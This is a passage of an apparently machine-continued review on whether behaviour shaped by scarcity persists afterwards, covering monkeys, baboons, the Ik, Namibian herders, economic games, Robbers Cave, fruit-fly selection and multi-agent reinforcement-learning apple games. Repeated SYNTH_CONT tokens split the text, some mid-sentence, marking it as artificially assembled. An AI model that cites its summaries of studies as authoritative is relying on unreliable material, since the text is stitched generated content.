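Tolerance had already fallen by more than half from its peak in 2018 while shade was still scarce, so a decline after the trees return would not be enough to confirm the instrumental reading. Testard and colleagues suggest that the monkeys at first drew together, as people do after a disaster, and later dropped the less useful ties. Researchers would have to show that tolerance falls faster where trees return than where they do not. Inheritance could also complicate this comparison, because if tolerance is partly genetic and the shortage lasts for generations, young monkeys could be born more tolerant without having experienced the shortage.

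### A baboon troop that stayed peaceful

A group's behavior can also outlast the individuals that began it. Kowalczyk and Pietrzak (2026), in *Sociability Under Anthropogenic Change*, summarize Robert Sapolsky and Lisa Share's 2004 study of olive baboons. Tuberculosis killed a disproportionate number of the more aggressive males in the group. The remaining baboons groomed each other more and spent more time close together. The group was still unusually tolerant after immigrants had replaced all the original males.

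The epidemic removed aggressive rivals rather than ending a shortage, so it resembles cases where the incentive disappears because the rivals change. The original males were gone, so their dispositions cannot explain why the tolerance persisted. The newcomers may have learned to be tolerant and kept the tendency, or they may have found that fighting gained them little in a group where others rarely fought. Similarly, a group can keep fighting because no member can safely stop alone. If some of the immigrant males had later moved to a more aggressive troop, their behavior there would have shown whether their tolerance was a lasting tendency or a response to the troop they were in.

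## People after famine, on poor pasture and in games whose rules change

The tolerance of Sapolsky's baboons outlasted the males that began it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull thought he had found a human group in which selfishness would last in the same way. Between 1964 and 1967, he did fieldwork among the Ik, a small group of farmers and foragers in the mountains of northeastern Uganda. In *The Mountain People* (1972), he called them "the loveless people" and described abandoned children and adults who snatched food from the old. Turnbull thought this selfishness was a cultural adaptation to scarcity, so entrenched that he proposed rounding up the Ik and scattering them across Uganda in groups of about ten, without regard to kinship.

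### The Ik fifty years after the famine

Turnbull's fieldwork coincided with a severe famine in 1965 and 1966. According to Sapiens' *Is a More Generous Society Possible?*, a neighboring tribe still calls it a "year of one cup", after the government's ration of one cup of maize per person.

Half a century later, Townsend, Aktipis and colleagues (2020), in *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda*, tested whether the Ik were unusually selfish. They used the Dictator Game, in which a player decides how much of a sum of money to give to another member of the community. The recipient has no say and neither person learns who the other is, so a player earns most by giving nothing. The 120 adult players came from 18 villages, and each received 2,000 Ugandan shillings, about a day's wage, in 20 coins. Thirty heard only the standard instructions. The researchers told some of the others that the recipient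 was in need, asked some about earth spirits that many Ik believe punish people who don't share, and did both with the rest.

Players with the standard instructions gave away 23% on average, and those who heard about both the needy recipient and the spirits gave significantly more. Across all four versions the average was about 30%, although the most common gift was nothing. The average was 35% in 17 comparable studies of other societies and 28% in a larger collection of experiments, mostly with Western participants.

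The Ik are ordinary by this standard, but it allows a wide range. From the 17 earlier studies, Townsend and colleagues calculated that the next society's average could plausibly fall anywhere between 19% and 52%. A group that was still moderately selfish because of a past famine could also fall within that range. On the other hand, the game may understate how generous the Ik are, because they share food and housing more readily than cash. Townsend often saw households share food, water and maize beer. One community had permanently taken in a widow and her baby from the Turkana, a neighboring people who often raid the Ik.

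These results are strong evidence against Turnbull's claim about Ik culture, since any selfishness he saw did not pass down to later generations. They are much weaker evidence about the people who lived through the famine. The players' average age was 34, and only those who were about 50 or older when the games began in 2016 had been alive during the famine. A sample this young might not have shown lasting selfishness even if every survivor had stayed selfish for life. Townsend and colleagues found no link between age and giving, which is slight evidence that the survivors had not stayed selfish either.

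A fifty-year gap also leaves unclear how quickly sharing returned. The linguist Bernd Heine visited in early 1983, 17 years after the famine, and found the Ik so different from Turnbull's description that he sometimes felt he was among another people. But he also found many errors in Turnbull's book, so the Ik may have had less to recover from than it suggests.

Townsend and colleagues agree with the anthropologist Robert Dirks, who compared famines across cultures and argued that starving people lose the physical capacity to cooperate. If so, the Ik never learned to be selfish, so they had nothing to unlearn when food returned. They would resemble the fruit flies that fought less after twelve hours without food, perhaps because the flies were too weak.

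The Ik may still have kept a disposition to stop sharing when famine returns. They went through another famine, and a cholera epidemic, in 1981. If the first famine had made its survivors readier to stop sharing, they should have stopped sooner in 1981 than adults too young to remember that first famine. Townsend and colleagues report no observations that would allow this comparison, but they do report that the Ik expect one another to share more during the annual hungry dry season. Townsend also told Sapiens that players who had experienced trauma seemed to give more than others, which she planned to study further.

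### Destroying a neighbor's money in Namibia

In *Resource Scarcity and Antisocial Behavior*, Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2014) examined whether living on permanently poor pasture affects how herders in southern Namibia treat each other when no pasture is at stake. The 120 participants were all Nama, shared a language and religion, and lived in one of two areas. One area produces 400 to 800 kilograms of plant growth per hectare in a season, and the other produces less than 100. The difference comes from the soil. Herders also need permission to move, so spiteful people are unlikely to have gathered on the poor land.

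The herders played the joy-of-destruction game, in which two anonymous players receive 10 Namibian dollars each and decide whether to pay 1 dollar to destroy 5 dollars of the other's money. Destroying leaves a player 1 dollar poorer than not destroying, whatever the other does. It also cannot stop the other player from destroying, because both decide at the same time.

On the poor pasture, 24 of 60 herders (40%) destroyed money, compared with 14 of 60 (23%) on the better pasture. If pasture made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance in the predicted direction about 4% of the time, and in either direction about 8% of the time. The evidence is only suggestive, although the difference remained when the researchers accounted for herd size, age and other characteristics.

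Fear of the other player does not explain the gap. The working paper *Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation* (2013) also reports what the herders expected their partners to do. Its percentages imply that about 15 herders on the poor pasture and 16 on the better one expected to lose money. Among them, 93% on the poor pasture destroyed their partner's money, compared with 69% on the better one. Among herders who expected no harm, 22% on the poor pasture and 7% on the better one did so. Seven of the ten additional acts of destruction on the poor pasture therefore came from herders who expected no harm. Some herders may have claimed to expect a loss to excuse destroying their partner's money, but that would make fear even less important.

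The herders on poor pasture still cooperated about as much as those on better pasture in a public goods game. In this game, each dollar that a player contributes to a common fund pays half a dollar to each of three group members, so the group gains but the contributor loses money. Contributions averaged 47% on the poor pasture and 45% on the better one. Of the 38 herders who destroyed money, 37 contributed something. Prediger and colleagues suggest that people cooperate when everyone can gain, but worry more about falling behind when nobody can.

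This worry makes sense on poor land, where grass that a neighbor's goats eat is lost to one's own. In the game, herders gain nothing from a neighbor's loss, so the experiment tests whether a tendency that may help under scarcity spreads to a situation where it doesn't. It can't show whether the tendency would fade if the shortage ended, because the pasture remained poor and the herders played at the end of the dry season, when grazing is scarcest.

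The review *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) cites an analysis of many experiments in which people destroyed money about 30% of the time when they could. The Namibian average of 32% is therefore typical, and the herders on better pasture destroyed money somewhat less often than most people. Small changes in procedure also affect the rate. In another experiment in rural Namibia, with 480 people, 30% destroyed money when their identity was hidden only from the other players, but 16% did so when they had to tell the experimenter their decision in person. That difference is nearly as large as the one between the two pastures.

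Jeon and Mago also describe an experiment by Chuah and colleagues that comes closer to testing persistence. It took place in Indonesia after the civil conflict of 1976 to 2005. People who had experienced the conflict destroyed more, especially when their partner belonged to a different ethnic group. However, these people had lived through violence rather than a shortage, and they may have had continuing reasons to distrust the other group.

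### Twenty minutes under different rules

Playing one game for a few minutes can affect behavior in the next. The Namibian herders contributed 5.30 dollars on average if they played the public goods game first, but 3.86 if they had just played the destruction game. In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) studied this kind of carryover by changing what people gained from cooperating.

Their participants first played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 4 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 or 6 points, depending on the version, and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns more points in any single round, but it may lead the same partner to stop cooperating in future rounds.

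Let δ be the chance that another round follows, and T the points for betraying a cooperator. Suppose the partner cooperates until betrayed and then always defects. The expected totals are

always cooperating = 4/(1 − δ)

always defecting = T + δ/(1 − δ)

In the long games, δ was 7/8 and T was 5, so cooperating was worth 32 points and defecting 12. In the short games, δ was 1/8 and T was 6, so cooperating was worth about 4.6 and defecting 6.1. Most people in the long games learned to cooperate, and most people in the short games learned to defect.

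After less than twenty minutes of play, the 96 participants played several anonymous games, each only once. In the Dictator Game, those who came from the long games gave 22.7% of their money, and those from the short games gave 9.5%. Differences in wealth cannot explain this, because Peysakhovich and Rand gave the short-game players a larger starting sum, and those players finished the first stage slightly richer. In an online version with 237 Americans, the recipients had taken no part in the earlier games, so the players had no reason to repay or punish them. Players from the long games gave an average of 27.4%, and those from the short games gave 16.5%.

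Only the players of long games kept up a behavior that no longer paid. Keeping the money is also the most profitable choice in the Dictator Game, so players who had faced harsh rules still had an incentive to be selfish, and their selfishness doesn't show that a learned behavior outlasted those rules. Every group played the first stage, so the long games may have made people more generous, the short games may have made them less so, or both.

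The carryover seems to depend on not thinking much about the new situation. Peysakhovich and Rand gave participants three arithmetic puzzles with tempting wrong answers. The earlier games clearly affected the 65 people who got at least one wrong, but had no reliable effect on the 31 who solved all three. The carryover therefore resembles a habit more than a considered change of values, although people who are good at puzzles may also have understood the payoffs better.

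The participants made their later decisions without learning the results of earlier ones, so they had little chance to adjust. Peysakhovich and Rand cite two experiments, by Duffy and Ochs and by Fréchette and Yuksel, in which players kept playing after a rule change made cooperation unprofitable. Some cooperation carried over at first, but it fell rapidly. *Would you behave cooperatively if nobody was watching?* describes people who came to the laboratory twice to share windfalls with strangers and had nothing to gain from generosity. This experience reduced their intuitive cooperation, much as extinction would.

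The end of a shortage is more like a move from short games to long ones, since cooperation becomes worthwhile. Players in another experiment who made that move cooperated at a high rate from the first long game, so the short games had apparently left them with little reluctance to cooperate. But Peysakhovich and Rand also cite work by Herz and Taubinsky, in which experience of highly competitive markets greatly and persistently reduced concern for fairness in a later bargaining game. The effect may therefore depend on the kind of competition people experience.

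Behavior can also persist because the players sustain it together. Chang (2024), in *Spillover Effects in Infinitely Repeated Games*, found that cooperation learned in favorable repeated games carried over to games in which it was harder to maintain, and lasted a long time. If each player still does better by cooperating as long as the other does, two people who start out expecting cooperation can keep it going even if neither has a lasting disposition to cooperate, and a pair who expect betrayal can likewise keep betraying each other. This is a form of hysteresis, in which the present state depends on past conditions as well as current ones.

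### Robbers Cave after the contests

Mutual expectations may also explain the best-known case of hostility outlasting a competition. In 1954, Muzafer Sherif and his coworkers brought 22 boys aged 11 and 12 to a summer camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma. In *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation*, Sherif, Harvey and colleagues describe how the boys formed two close-knit groups, the Rattlers and the Eagles. The groups then met in a series of contests that only one side could win, and became hostile to each other.

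The hostility outlasted the contests. According to the summary *Conflict Theory* (2023), after two days of cooling off the boys still described their own group very favorably and the other very unfavorably. Bringing the groups together made matters worse. Relations improved when the staff set tasks that the groups could complete only by working together.

Two days is a short time, and the boys still faced the same rivals. A Rattler who became friendly on his own could expect little kindness from the Eagles, and meeting them gave him fresh evidence of their hostility. The joint tasks gave both sides a reason to get along, and their behavior changed accordingly, as the instrumental reading predicts. To find out how long the hostility would have lasted by itself, Sherif would have needed other groups that had the contests but no joint tasks afterward.

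Later critics doubt that the contests alone produced the hostility. Sherif had run a similar camp at Middle Grove, New York, in 1953. Neatorama's *A Real-life Lord of the Flies* (2018), drawing on Gina Perry's book *The Lost Boys*, recounts that the boys there did not turn on each other. They helped put a fallen tent back up and became suspicious of the staff. One said, "Maybe you just wanted to see what our reactions would be." Sherif then manipulated the boys at Robbers Cave in a different way. *Them and Us* (2018), the Dublin Review of Books' review of Perry's book, concludes that Sherif now appears to have manipulated the experiment to fit his theory, but that the theory may still be right.

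This criticism also affects what the experiment shows about persistence. If the staff encouraged the boys to fight, ending the contests did not remove the whole incentive, because the same adults were still running the camp. The failure at Middle Grove shows that competition between groups of boys does not reliably produce hostility.

### Impatience among people with little money

People with little money more often choose a small reward soon over a larger one later. Psychologists and economists disagree about whether this would change if those people had more money.

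Tunney and James (2022), in *Individual differences in decision-making*, studied 1,062 people aged 50 to 74 from the English Longitudinal Study of Ageing. Each person made 12 choices between £25 in two weeks and a larger sum, from £26 to £45, in one or two months. On average they chose the larger sum 7.7 times. People in the two most deprived fifths of neighborhoods chose it about 1.1 fewer times than people in the least deprived fifth, after Tunney and James adjusted for age, gender, occupation and schooling. When they instead adjusted for mental ability and how people ranked their own social status, the gap for the most deprived fifth shrank to 0.8 and was no longer statistically significant.

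According to Tunney and James, Eldar Shafir and colleagues argue that shortage focuses attention on immediate needs. In experiments by Shafir's group, participants with small budgets borrowed more than those with large ones, and at higher interest rates. The experimenters had assigned the budgets, so a lifetime of poverty could not explain the difference. If this account is right, people should stop making such choices once they have enough.

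Tunney and James favor a different account, in which people who experience scarcity, especially as children, learn to take what is available now because they expect the future to be unreliable. In this account, the strategy becomes a stable trait, much as in the models of sensitive periods, and leaves people more prone to debt, addiction and obesity even when resources are plentiful. They cite evidence that children who struggled to wait for a treat had worse outcomes as adults, but acknowledge that they cannot tell from their own data which of the two accounts is right.

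But they measured choices only once and compared people by where those people lived at the time. Many people in deprived areas have probably been short of money for much of their lives, and both accounts predict that they will be impatient. The accounts differ over people who grew up poor and now live comfortably. If scarcity works through attention, these people should choose as their neighbors do. If it creates a stable trait, they should still be less patient. If it creates a conditional disposition, they should match their neighbors until money becomes short again, then become impatient sooner or more strongly than those neighbors would.

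Impatience may also be sensible for someone who is short of cash. Choosing £30 in a month over £25 in two weeks brings a 20% gain, but that may not be worth a missed rent payment. Impatience may also lead to poverty rather than result from it, since people who prefer money now may save less and end up in poorer areas. The childhood evidence has a similar weakness, because a child who grows up poor often remains poor. Someone who is impatient at both five and sixty may have a stable trait, or may have been responding to the same shortage all along.

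## Traits selected under food shortage once food is plentiful

Someone who is impatient all their life may have inherited the tendency. Selection can spread a behavior that no individual learned. In an overcrowded culture of fly larvae, for example, those that eat faster for genetic reasons are more likely to survive and pass the trait on.

Breeders predict such changes with a short equation:

R = h²S

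S is the difference between the trait's average among the animals that become parents and its average in the whole population. The heritability h², between 0 and 1, is the share of that difference that passes to the offspring. R is the resulting change in the population's average in one generation.

Suppose a long shortage has raised a population's aggression by 3 standard deviations, and aggression has a heritability of 0.3. Food then becomes plentiful, and fighting does more harm than good, so the animals that become parents are on average 0.5 standard deviations milder than the population. By the breeder's equation, aggression falls by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 standard deviations per generation, and undoing the change takes 20 generations. But if aggression merely stops helping, aggressive and mild animals leave equally many offspring, and the equation predicts that aggression will stay at its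 raised level unless something else lowers it.

The response is also zero if h² is zero, as it would be if selection had eliminated every gene variant that makes animals milder. Any animal that was still mild would be so because of its circumstances, and its offspring would be as aggressive as the rest until mutation or immigration reintroduced such variants.

Twenty generations is optimistic even with reverse selection, because selection usually weakens as the population approaches its new best value. If S is always one sixth of the remaining distance, it starts at 0.5 as before, but each generation removes only 5% of what is left. After 20 generations, the population is still about 1.1 standard deviations too aggressive, and removing nine tenths of the change takes 45 generations. The arithmetic is the same as in the value-update rule with a learning rate of 0.05, although no individual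 animal is learning.

### Crowded flies with more room

Joshi, Castillo and Mueller (2003), in *The contribution of ancestry, chance, and past and ongoing selection*, studied fruit flies returned to plentiful food after generations of shortage. Five populations had spent 65 generations with extremely crowded larvae, eventually about 1,500 in a vial with 4 milliliters of food. Five control populations had about 80 larvae in 6 milliliters. The researchers counted how many times a minute a larva's mouthparts moved back and forth, which strongly predicts how well larvae compete when food is short.

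Before each bite count, every population spent a full generation without crowding, and the test larvae grew up with more yeast than they could eat. Larvae from the crowded populations still took about 15 more bites a minute than the controls, a difference of 1.88 standard deviations. These larvae had never experienced a shortage, so they could not have learned to eat fast because of one.

The researchers then divided the descendants of each population between bottles with little larval food and bottles with twice as much. In the bottles with more food, the descendants of crowded flies slowed their feeding to roughly the controls' rate within 15 to 20 generations, or about 14 months at most. By generation 20, having ancestors from the crowded populations changed a larva's feeding rate by only 1.5 bites a minute, compared with 13.1 for the amount of food in its own line's bottles.

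At generations 3 and 6, the new conditions had no reliable effect on eating speed. By generation 12, the descendants of crowded flies in the better-supplied bottles ate reliably more slowly than their relatives in the poorly supplied ones. Someone who had stopped the experiment after six generations might have concluded that fast eating was permanent.

If feeding rate had a heritability of 0.3, a fall of 1.88 standard deviations in 20 generations would require an average S of about 0.31. Fast eating must therefore have been a real disadvantage once there was more food. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to inefficient use of food, since larvae from fast-feeding populations need more food to develop fully. *Evolution of behavior by density-dependent natural selection* (1991) describes an earlier experiment with consistent results. Researchers moved six populations into crowded cultures after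 nearly 200 generations at low density. Within 25 generations, their larvae ate faster, and the populations grew faster than before when crowded but more slowly when uncrowded.

The quick return also shows that the crowded populations had kept plenty of genetic variation, since they could not have slowed down so quickly without it. Their feeding rate had leveled off by generation 65, probably because eating even faster no longer brought any advantage, rather than because selection had run out of variants.

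The switch from shortage to plenty also changed other conditions. Flies in the better-supplied bottles got little yeast as adults, while those in the poorly supplied bottles got a lot, so some of the selection may have come from the adult diet. Crowded larvae also have to cope with one another's waste. Nagarajan, Natarajan and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptation to larval crowding in Drosophila ananassae and Drosophila nasuta nasuta*, found that two other fly species became better competitors under crowding without eating faster.

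### Returns that stop halfway

Other traits in the same species have returned less consistently. Henrique Teotónio and Michael Rose selected flies for at least 100 generations, some for surviving starvation and others for reproducing early, midway or late in life (summarized in Genome Biology, 2000). They then put the flies back into their ancestral conditions for 50 generations. Some traits returned completely, some did not change significantly, and others moved back quickly at first but stalled before reaching their ancestral values. A shortage of genetic diversity did not seem to explain the incomplete returns.

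If selection weakens as a trait nears its best value, the trait should change more slowly, which can look like a stall. Weakening selection does not explain the traits that never changed. Joshi and colleagues think the main obstacle to reversal in flies is that a gene variant's effect can depend on the animal's living conditions. They speculate that evolution reverses more easily in a uniform laboratory than in nature, where conditions vary more. If so, the complete return of feeding rate is a poor guide to wild populations.

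Teotónio, Chelo and colleagues (2009), in *Experimental evolution reveals natural selection on standing genetic variation*, found that flies returned to ancestral conditions had become as well adapted to them as their ancestors were, but that the frequencies of their gene variants had only partly reverted. This genetic hysteresis might produce something like savings, with the population evolving its old response faster the second time. An experimenter could test this by crowding recovered populations again alongside populations that had never been crowded.

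### Why some traits outlast their use

Relaxed selection occurs when a change in the environment weakens or removes a pressure that used to maintain a trait. *Relaxed selection in the wild* (Lahti, Johnson and colleagues, 2009) reviews what happens to such traits. Most of its cases involve predators, parasites or poisons, but its reasoning applies equally to behavior that evolved under food shortage.

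Traits that also harm their carriers should disappear first. Some mosquitoes resist insecticide because they make an altered form of an enzyme that their nervous system needs. The altered enzyme works less well, and resistant mosquitoes tend to be smaller, survive the winter less often and get eaten by predators more often, so they are often at a disadvantage where nobody sprays. Immigration can speed up the loss of a trait. Worms at a site polluted with cadmium lost much of their resistance to it within 9 to 18 generations of the cleanup, probably in part because nonresistant worms moved in.

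A trait's drawbacks can also shrink over time, as new mutations reduce its side effects. In one population of potato beetles, one of the drawbacks of insecticide resistance declined between 1999 and 2005. A behavior that evolved over a very long shortage might last longer afterwards than one that evolved quickly, because its drawbacks have had more time to diminish.

A trait that does not reduce fitness can still decay, because harmful mutations accumulate when selection no longer removes them. The breeder's equation does not include this effect. The decay can be extremely slow. In trembling aspens, which can spread without sex, mutation buildup reduces sexual fitness by an estimated 0.0001 to 0.001 a year. At that rate, losing a tenth of sexual fitness takes between 100 and 1,000 years.

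Other traits last because they are still useful. Tammar wallabies can keep their defenses against predators as long as at least one kind of predator remains. Similarly, aggression that evolved in competition for food may still help an animal win mates or territory when food is plentiful.

A useless behavior can also persist if it shares genes with a useful one, because selection for the useful behavior maintains both. Lahti and colleagues expect this to be common, because mating, feeding and avoiding predators often depend on the same nerves and hormones, but they note that nobody had directly demonstrated it in a natural population. In the laboratory, feeding behavior can change when experimenters select for something else, so an unusual way of foraging doesn't prove that a population evolved under food shortage. In *Evolution of larval foraging behaviour in Drosophila*, Mueller, Folk and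 colleagues measured how far fly larvae traveled while foraging. Lines selected for rapid development traveled farther than their controls, and lines selected to tolerate ammonia and urea in their food traveled less far.

Behavior often outlasts the bodily traits that evolved with it. California ground squirrels near Lake Tahoe have lived without predatory snakes for an estimated 70,000 years. They have lost nearly all their resistance to rattlesnake venom, yet they still recognize a rattlesnake and throw sand at it. Arctic ground squirrels, which have been free of snakes for about three million years, have lost both. One likely reason the Tahoe squirrels kept the behavior is that a squirrel that never meets a snake never performs it, so selection can act only on the burden of maintaining the ability, which may be tiny.

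A behavior that disappears has not necessarily evolved away, either. Moose that grow up without predators are less vigilant, but mothers that lose calves to returning wolves quickly become more vigilant, so they had the capacity all along.

### Inherited behavior and inherited rules

An animal can inherit a fixed amount of a behavior or a rule that adjusts the behavior to the food supply. In the simplest case,

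behavior = a + b × shortage

where shortage is 0 when food is plentiful and 1 in a famine. The inherited number a is how much of the behavior the animal shows regardless of food, and b is how much a famine adds.

Suppose one population evolves a constant level of a behavior (a = 3, b = 0), and another evolves the behavior only as a response to famine (a = 0, b = 3). The two behave identically in a famine, so if food is always short, selection doesn't favor one over the other. When food returns, the first population stays at 3 and the second drops to 0 at once. If the behavior reduces fitness when food is plentiful, selection will gradually reduce it in the first population. It can hardly reduce the second population's response to famine, because that response no longer appears. After many generations of plenty, the second population may therefore respond more strongly to the next famine,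 even though it seemed to recover immediately from the last one.

Some fly larvae, called rovers, travel farther while feeding than others, called sitters, mainly because of differences in a single gene named *foraging*. *How Social Experience and Environment Impacts Behavioural Plasticity in Drosophila* describes an experiment, published by Marla Sokolowski and colleagues in 1997, in which several generations of crowding favored rovers. That result does not show whether rovers decline when crowding ends. They would decline if sitters had an advantage in uncrowded cultures, but not if the two types did equally well there.

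In *Foraging actively can be advantageous in heterogeneous environments* (2025), rovers covered more ground than sitters whether food was clumped or patchy, and both types generally covered more when it was patchy. The best-fitting model gave the two types different starting levels but the same response to the layout of the food, which corresponds to a different a and the same b in the formula, with patchiness in place of shortage. A rover's movement therefore depended on both its type and its surroundings.

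Cannibalism is a more striking case, because fruit fly larvae normally eat rotting plant matter. *Predatory cannibalism in Drosophila melanogaster larvae* (Vijendravarma, Narasimha and Kawecki, 2013) reports that young larvae in crowded cultures left their food to attack larger ones that had stopped feeding and were about to pupate. The attackers rasped through the victim's skin with their mouth hooks, others joined them, and they usually ate the victim within an hour or two.

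The researchers compared two groups of six populations. One group had spent 118 generations on food with a quarter of the usual nutrients, and the other had always had standard food. They put 25 young larvae from one population in a vial with ten potential victims and nothing else to eat. Almost twice as many victims died when the young larvae came from the malnourished populations. These larvae also gathered faster around an injured victim. They and their parents had grown up on standard food, so neither their own hunger nor their mothers' could explain the difference.

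The result shows that the difference is inherited, but not whether it is a difference in baseline cannibalism or in the response to hunger. The vials contained no food, so all the larvae faced an acute shortage during the test. Larvae from the malnourished populations might have been no more cannibalistic than the others if food had been available. The species does respond to hunger, since larvae deprived of protein for 24 hours gathered around an injured victim faster than well-fed ones. But Vijendravarma and colleagues sometimes saw larvae feed on injured companions even with ample fresh food around them, so abundant food does not eliminate cannibalism. *Relatedness modulates density-dependent cannibalism rates in Drosophila* reports that kinship also matters, with larvae of two species more likely to eat victims that were not their relatives.

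The experiments did not test whether the malnourished populations would lose the tendency over many generations of good food. The populations spent only two or so generations on standard food before the tests, which at the rate in the first example would have reduced the tendency by only 0.3 standard deviations. How long it would last probably depends on how often larvae got to use it. At standard density and with larvae of the same age, few left the food to hunt, so cannibalism would rarely help or harm the larvae inclined to it, and selection against it would be weak. Fast eating would be exposed to selection more often, because a larva does it at every meal.

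### Simulated evolution of greed and social rewards

In computer simulations, researchers can test evolved agents one at a time and control exactly how much food is available. Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023), in *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, let thousands of agents evolve in a world where food spreads from existing food, so eating everything in one place leaves nothing to grow back. Each agent is controlled by a neural network whose connections stay fixed during the agent's life and mutate only when passed to offspring, though a memory lets the agent react to recent events. The agents receive no reward. They reproduce if they keep their energy high enough and die if it falls too low.

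The researchers took 50 agents from the end of a run and tested each one alone, with little, moderate or abundant food that did not grow back. They measured greed as

greed = periods in which the agent ate ÷ periods in which it saw food

with each period lasting 20 time steps. Nine of the 50 agents were reliably greedier when food was scarce than when it was abundant. In the world where they evolved, such agents stayed near abundant food and ate sparingly while it spread. The other 41 showed no reliable difference. Many agents of this second type traveled in straight lines and ate whatever they came across.

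The two types evolved side by side, so the same history of boom and shortage produced both an inherited rule and what looks like a fixed behavior. A varying food supply, unlike constant famine, lets selection favor the rule, but here selection did not eliminate the alternative. However, finding no reliable difference in greed is weaker evidence than showing that greed stayed constant, and the result comes from a single run. The population collapsed in three of the five runs the researchers started.

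Competition could make the agents greedier even when food was abundant. When the researchers allowed reproduction during the test, consumption per agent rose as new agents appeared. The group then slowed down again and spread out, and its members stayed near food without eating it. The added greed was a temporary reaction to other agents, and it faded without any change in the agents' networks.

In Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, the agents do learn during their lives, and what they inherit is a set of likes and dislikes. Each simulated prey animal starts with a random neural network and learns to act so as to earn as much reward as possible. Its genes determine how rewarding it finds food, movement, predators and other prey. The social part of its reward at each time step is

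0.1 × w × closeness of the nearest prey

where closeness runs from 0 to 1, and w is the inherited weight. An animal with w = −20 loses 2 points for every step that it spends touching another, and so learns to keep away.

Kanagawa and Doya ran separate simulations in which 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 food items appeared per time step. With less food, more of the prey evolved a negative w. They explain that foraging alone becomes more important than grouping together for safety. But the simulations with the least food also had fewer predators, about 18 on average compared with 23 at the middle food level, so prey had less to gain from grouping. Many runs also ended in extinction, and the comparison at the highest food level includes only the 5 of 13 runs that did not.

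The simulations did not switch a population from scarce to plentiful food, but the reward formula shows what would happen to the first animals born after such a switch. The formula does not depend on the food supply, so a newborn with w = −20 would still lose points near other prey and would learn to avoid them. This avoidance would be instrumental in relation to the animal's own rewards, and further experience would not extinguish it, because company would still be unpleasant. Only selection over later generations could change that, and only if sociable animals left more offspring once food was plentiful.

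## Learning agents that compete for scarce apples

Kanagawa and Doya's prey differed in what they found rewarding. In two 2017 experiments, DeepMind researchers gave every agent the same reward, one point per apple, and let it learn everything else. When apples were scarce, many agents learned to attack each other. These experiments were the start of research on scarcity and aggression in multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn in a shared world.

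### The Gathering game

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) put two players on a grid with apples. At each step, a player can move, turn, stand still or fire a beam straight ahead. An apple earns one point and grows back after a fixed number of steps. A player hit twice disappears from the game for a while. Hits don't change either player's score, so the only reason to attack is to have the apples to oneself.

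Each player learned with a deep Q-network, a neural network that uses what the player can see to estimate the value of each action, counting both immediate and later rewards. The players learned independently, without modeling what the other was learning, so each treated its rival as a changeable part of the environment.

The researchers varied how long apples took to grow back and how long a hit player stayed out of the game. They trained players separately in each condition for 40 million steps, then counted how often the players fired while both were in the game. Players fired often when apples grew back slowly or when a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less often when apples were plentiful or removals were short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When the rate of firing changed later, it almost always rose.

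A rough calculation shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a player collects a apples per step while its rival is present and b per step when alone. An attack takes k steps, during which the player collects nothing, and removes the rival for T steps. The player's gain in apples is

T(b − a) − ka

If one player can collect all the apples alone, b is twice a, and attacking gains apples whenever T is larger than k. For example, with a = 0.1, k = 10 and T = 25, an attack gains 1.5 apples. If apples grow back faster than two players can collect them, removing the rival doesn't help, so b equals a. With a and b both at 0.5 and the same k and T, an attack loses 5 apples. Leibo and colleagues found that when apples were very abundant, even players that weighted future rewards heavily did not learn to attack.

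Players with larger networks were more aggressive. The researchers think this is because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples. A peaceful player may therefore have had a reason to attack but lacked the skill.

No player in these comparisons learned with scarce apples and then continued learning with plentiful ones. The firing rates therefore show what players learn when apples are scarce, but not how much of that behavior persists after the shortage ends.

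### The commons game

In Gathering, apples grow back no matter how many the players take. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes a game in which groups of agents can destroy their own food supply. An empty spot with more than four apples nearby has a 10% chance of growing a new one at each step. With one or two apples nearby the chance is 1%, and with none it is zero until the next round, when all the apples return. A single hit with the beam removes an agent for 25 steps, again without directly affecting points.

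An agent alone on a small map learned to leave enough apples for the supply to recover. In a group, another agent may take any apple that one leaves. Training in a group went through three phases.

For about the first 900 rounds, apples were plentiful and the agents tagged each other less and less. The researchers report that the agents found no benefit in tagging and quickly stopped, but the training method probably contributed to the decline. The agents began by choosing all their actions at random, and the share of random choices gradually fell to 10%. With eight actions available, random choice alone produces a tag on one step in eight at the start and one in 80 at the end. The agents may therefore never have had a learned tendency to tag, even though the decline looks like extinction.

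The agents then became so good at harvesting that they had picked all the apples on the map about halfway through each round. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random.

After about 1,500 rounds, tagging returned. Agents first tagged rivals when very few apples were left, and later did so "in situations of greater and greater abundance". Meanwhile, the harvest recovered to slightly above its original level. Each tag removed an agent from the game for a while, so fewer agents harvested at once and the apples had time to grow back. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents often ran out of apples before the end of the round. *Gossip Agents* (2026) therefore attributes the lasting supply in this game to agents excluding rivals rather than to voluntary restraint.

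### Why tagging spread to times of plenty

The agents learned to tag during a shortage and went on tagging when apples were abundant. They probably still had an incentive to tag, because the abundance was partly a result of the agents removing each other. Their continued tagging is therefore not clear evidence of a lasting disposition.

Perolat and colleagues compared agents that tagged with agents that did not. Late in training, an agent that tagged collected more apples than one that did not, regardless of how many others tagged. The group did best when seven of its members did not tag, but any of the seven would have gained by starting. The agents also gave future rewards enough weight to protect apples before they ran short. Each step of delay reduced a reward's value by 1%, so an apple 25 steps away kept 78% of its full value (0.99²⁵), and one 100 steps away kept 37%.

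However, these comparisons cover whole rounds, so an agent that gbains a lot by tagging when apples are short could come out ahead even if it wastes a little time tagging at other times. Some of the tagging when apples are plentiful may be generalization from similar situations. Each agent's network was small and used the same connections for everything the agent saw. If an agent learned that tagging was worthwhile with three apples in view, its estimate of the value of tagging with ten would probably rise too. Rats make a similar error when they press a lever in a box where pressing has never produced food.

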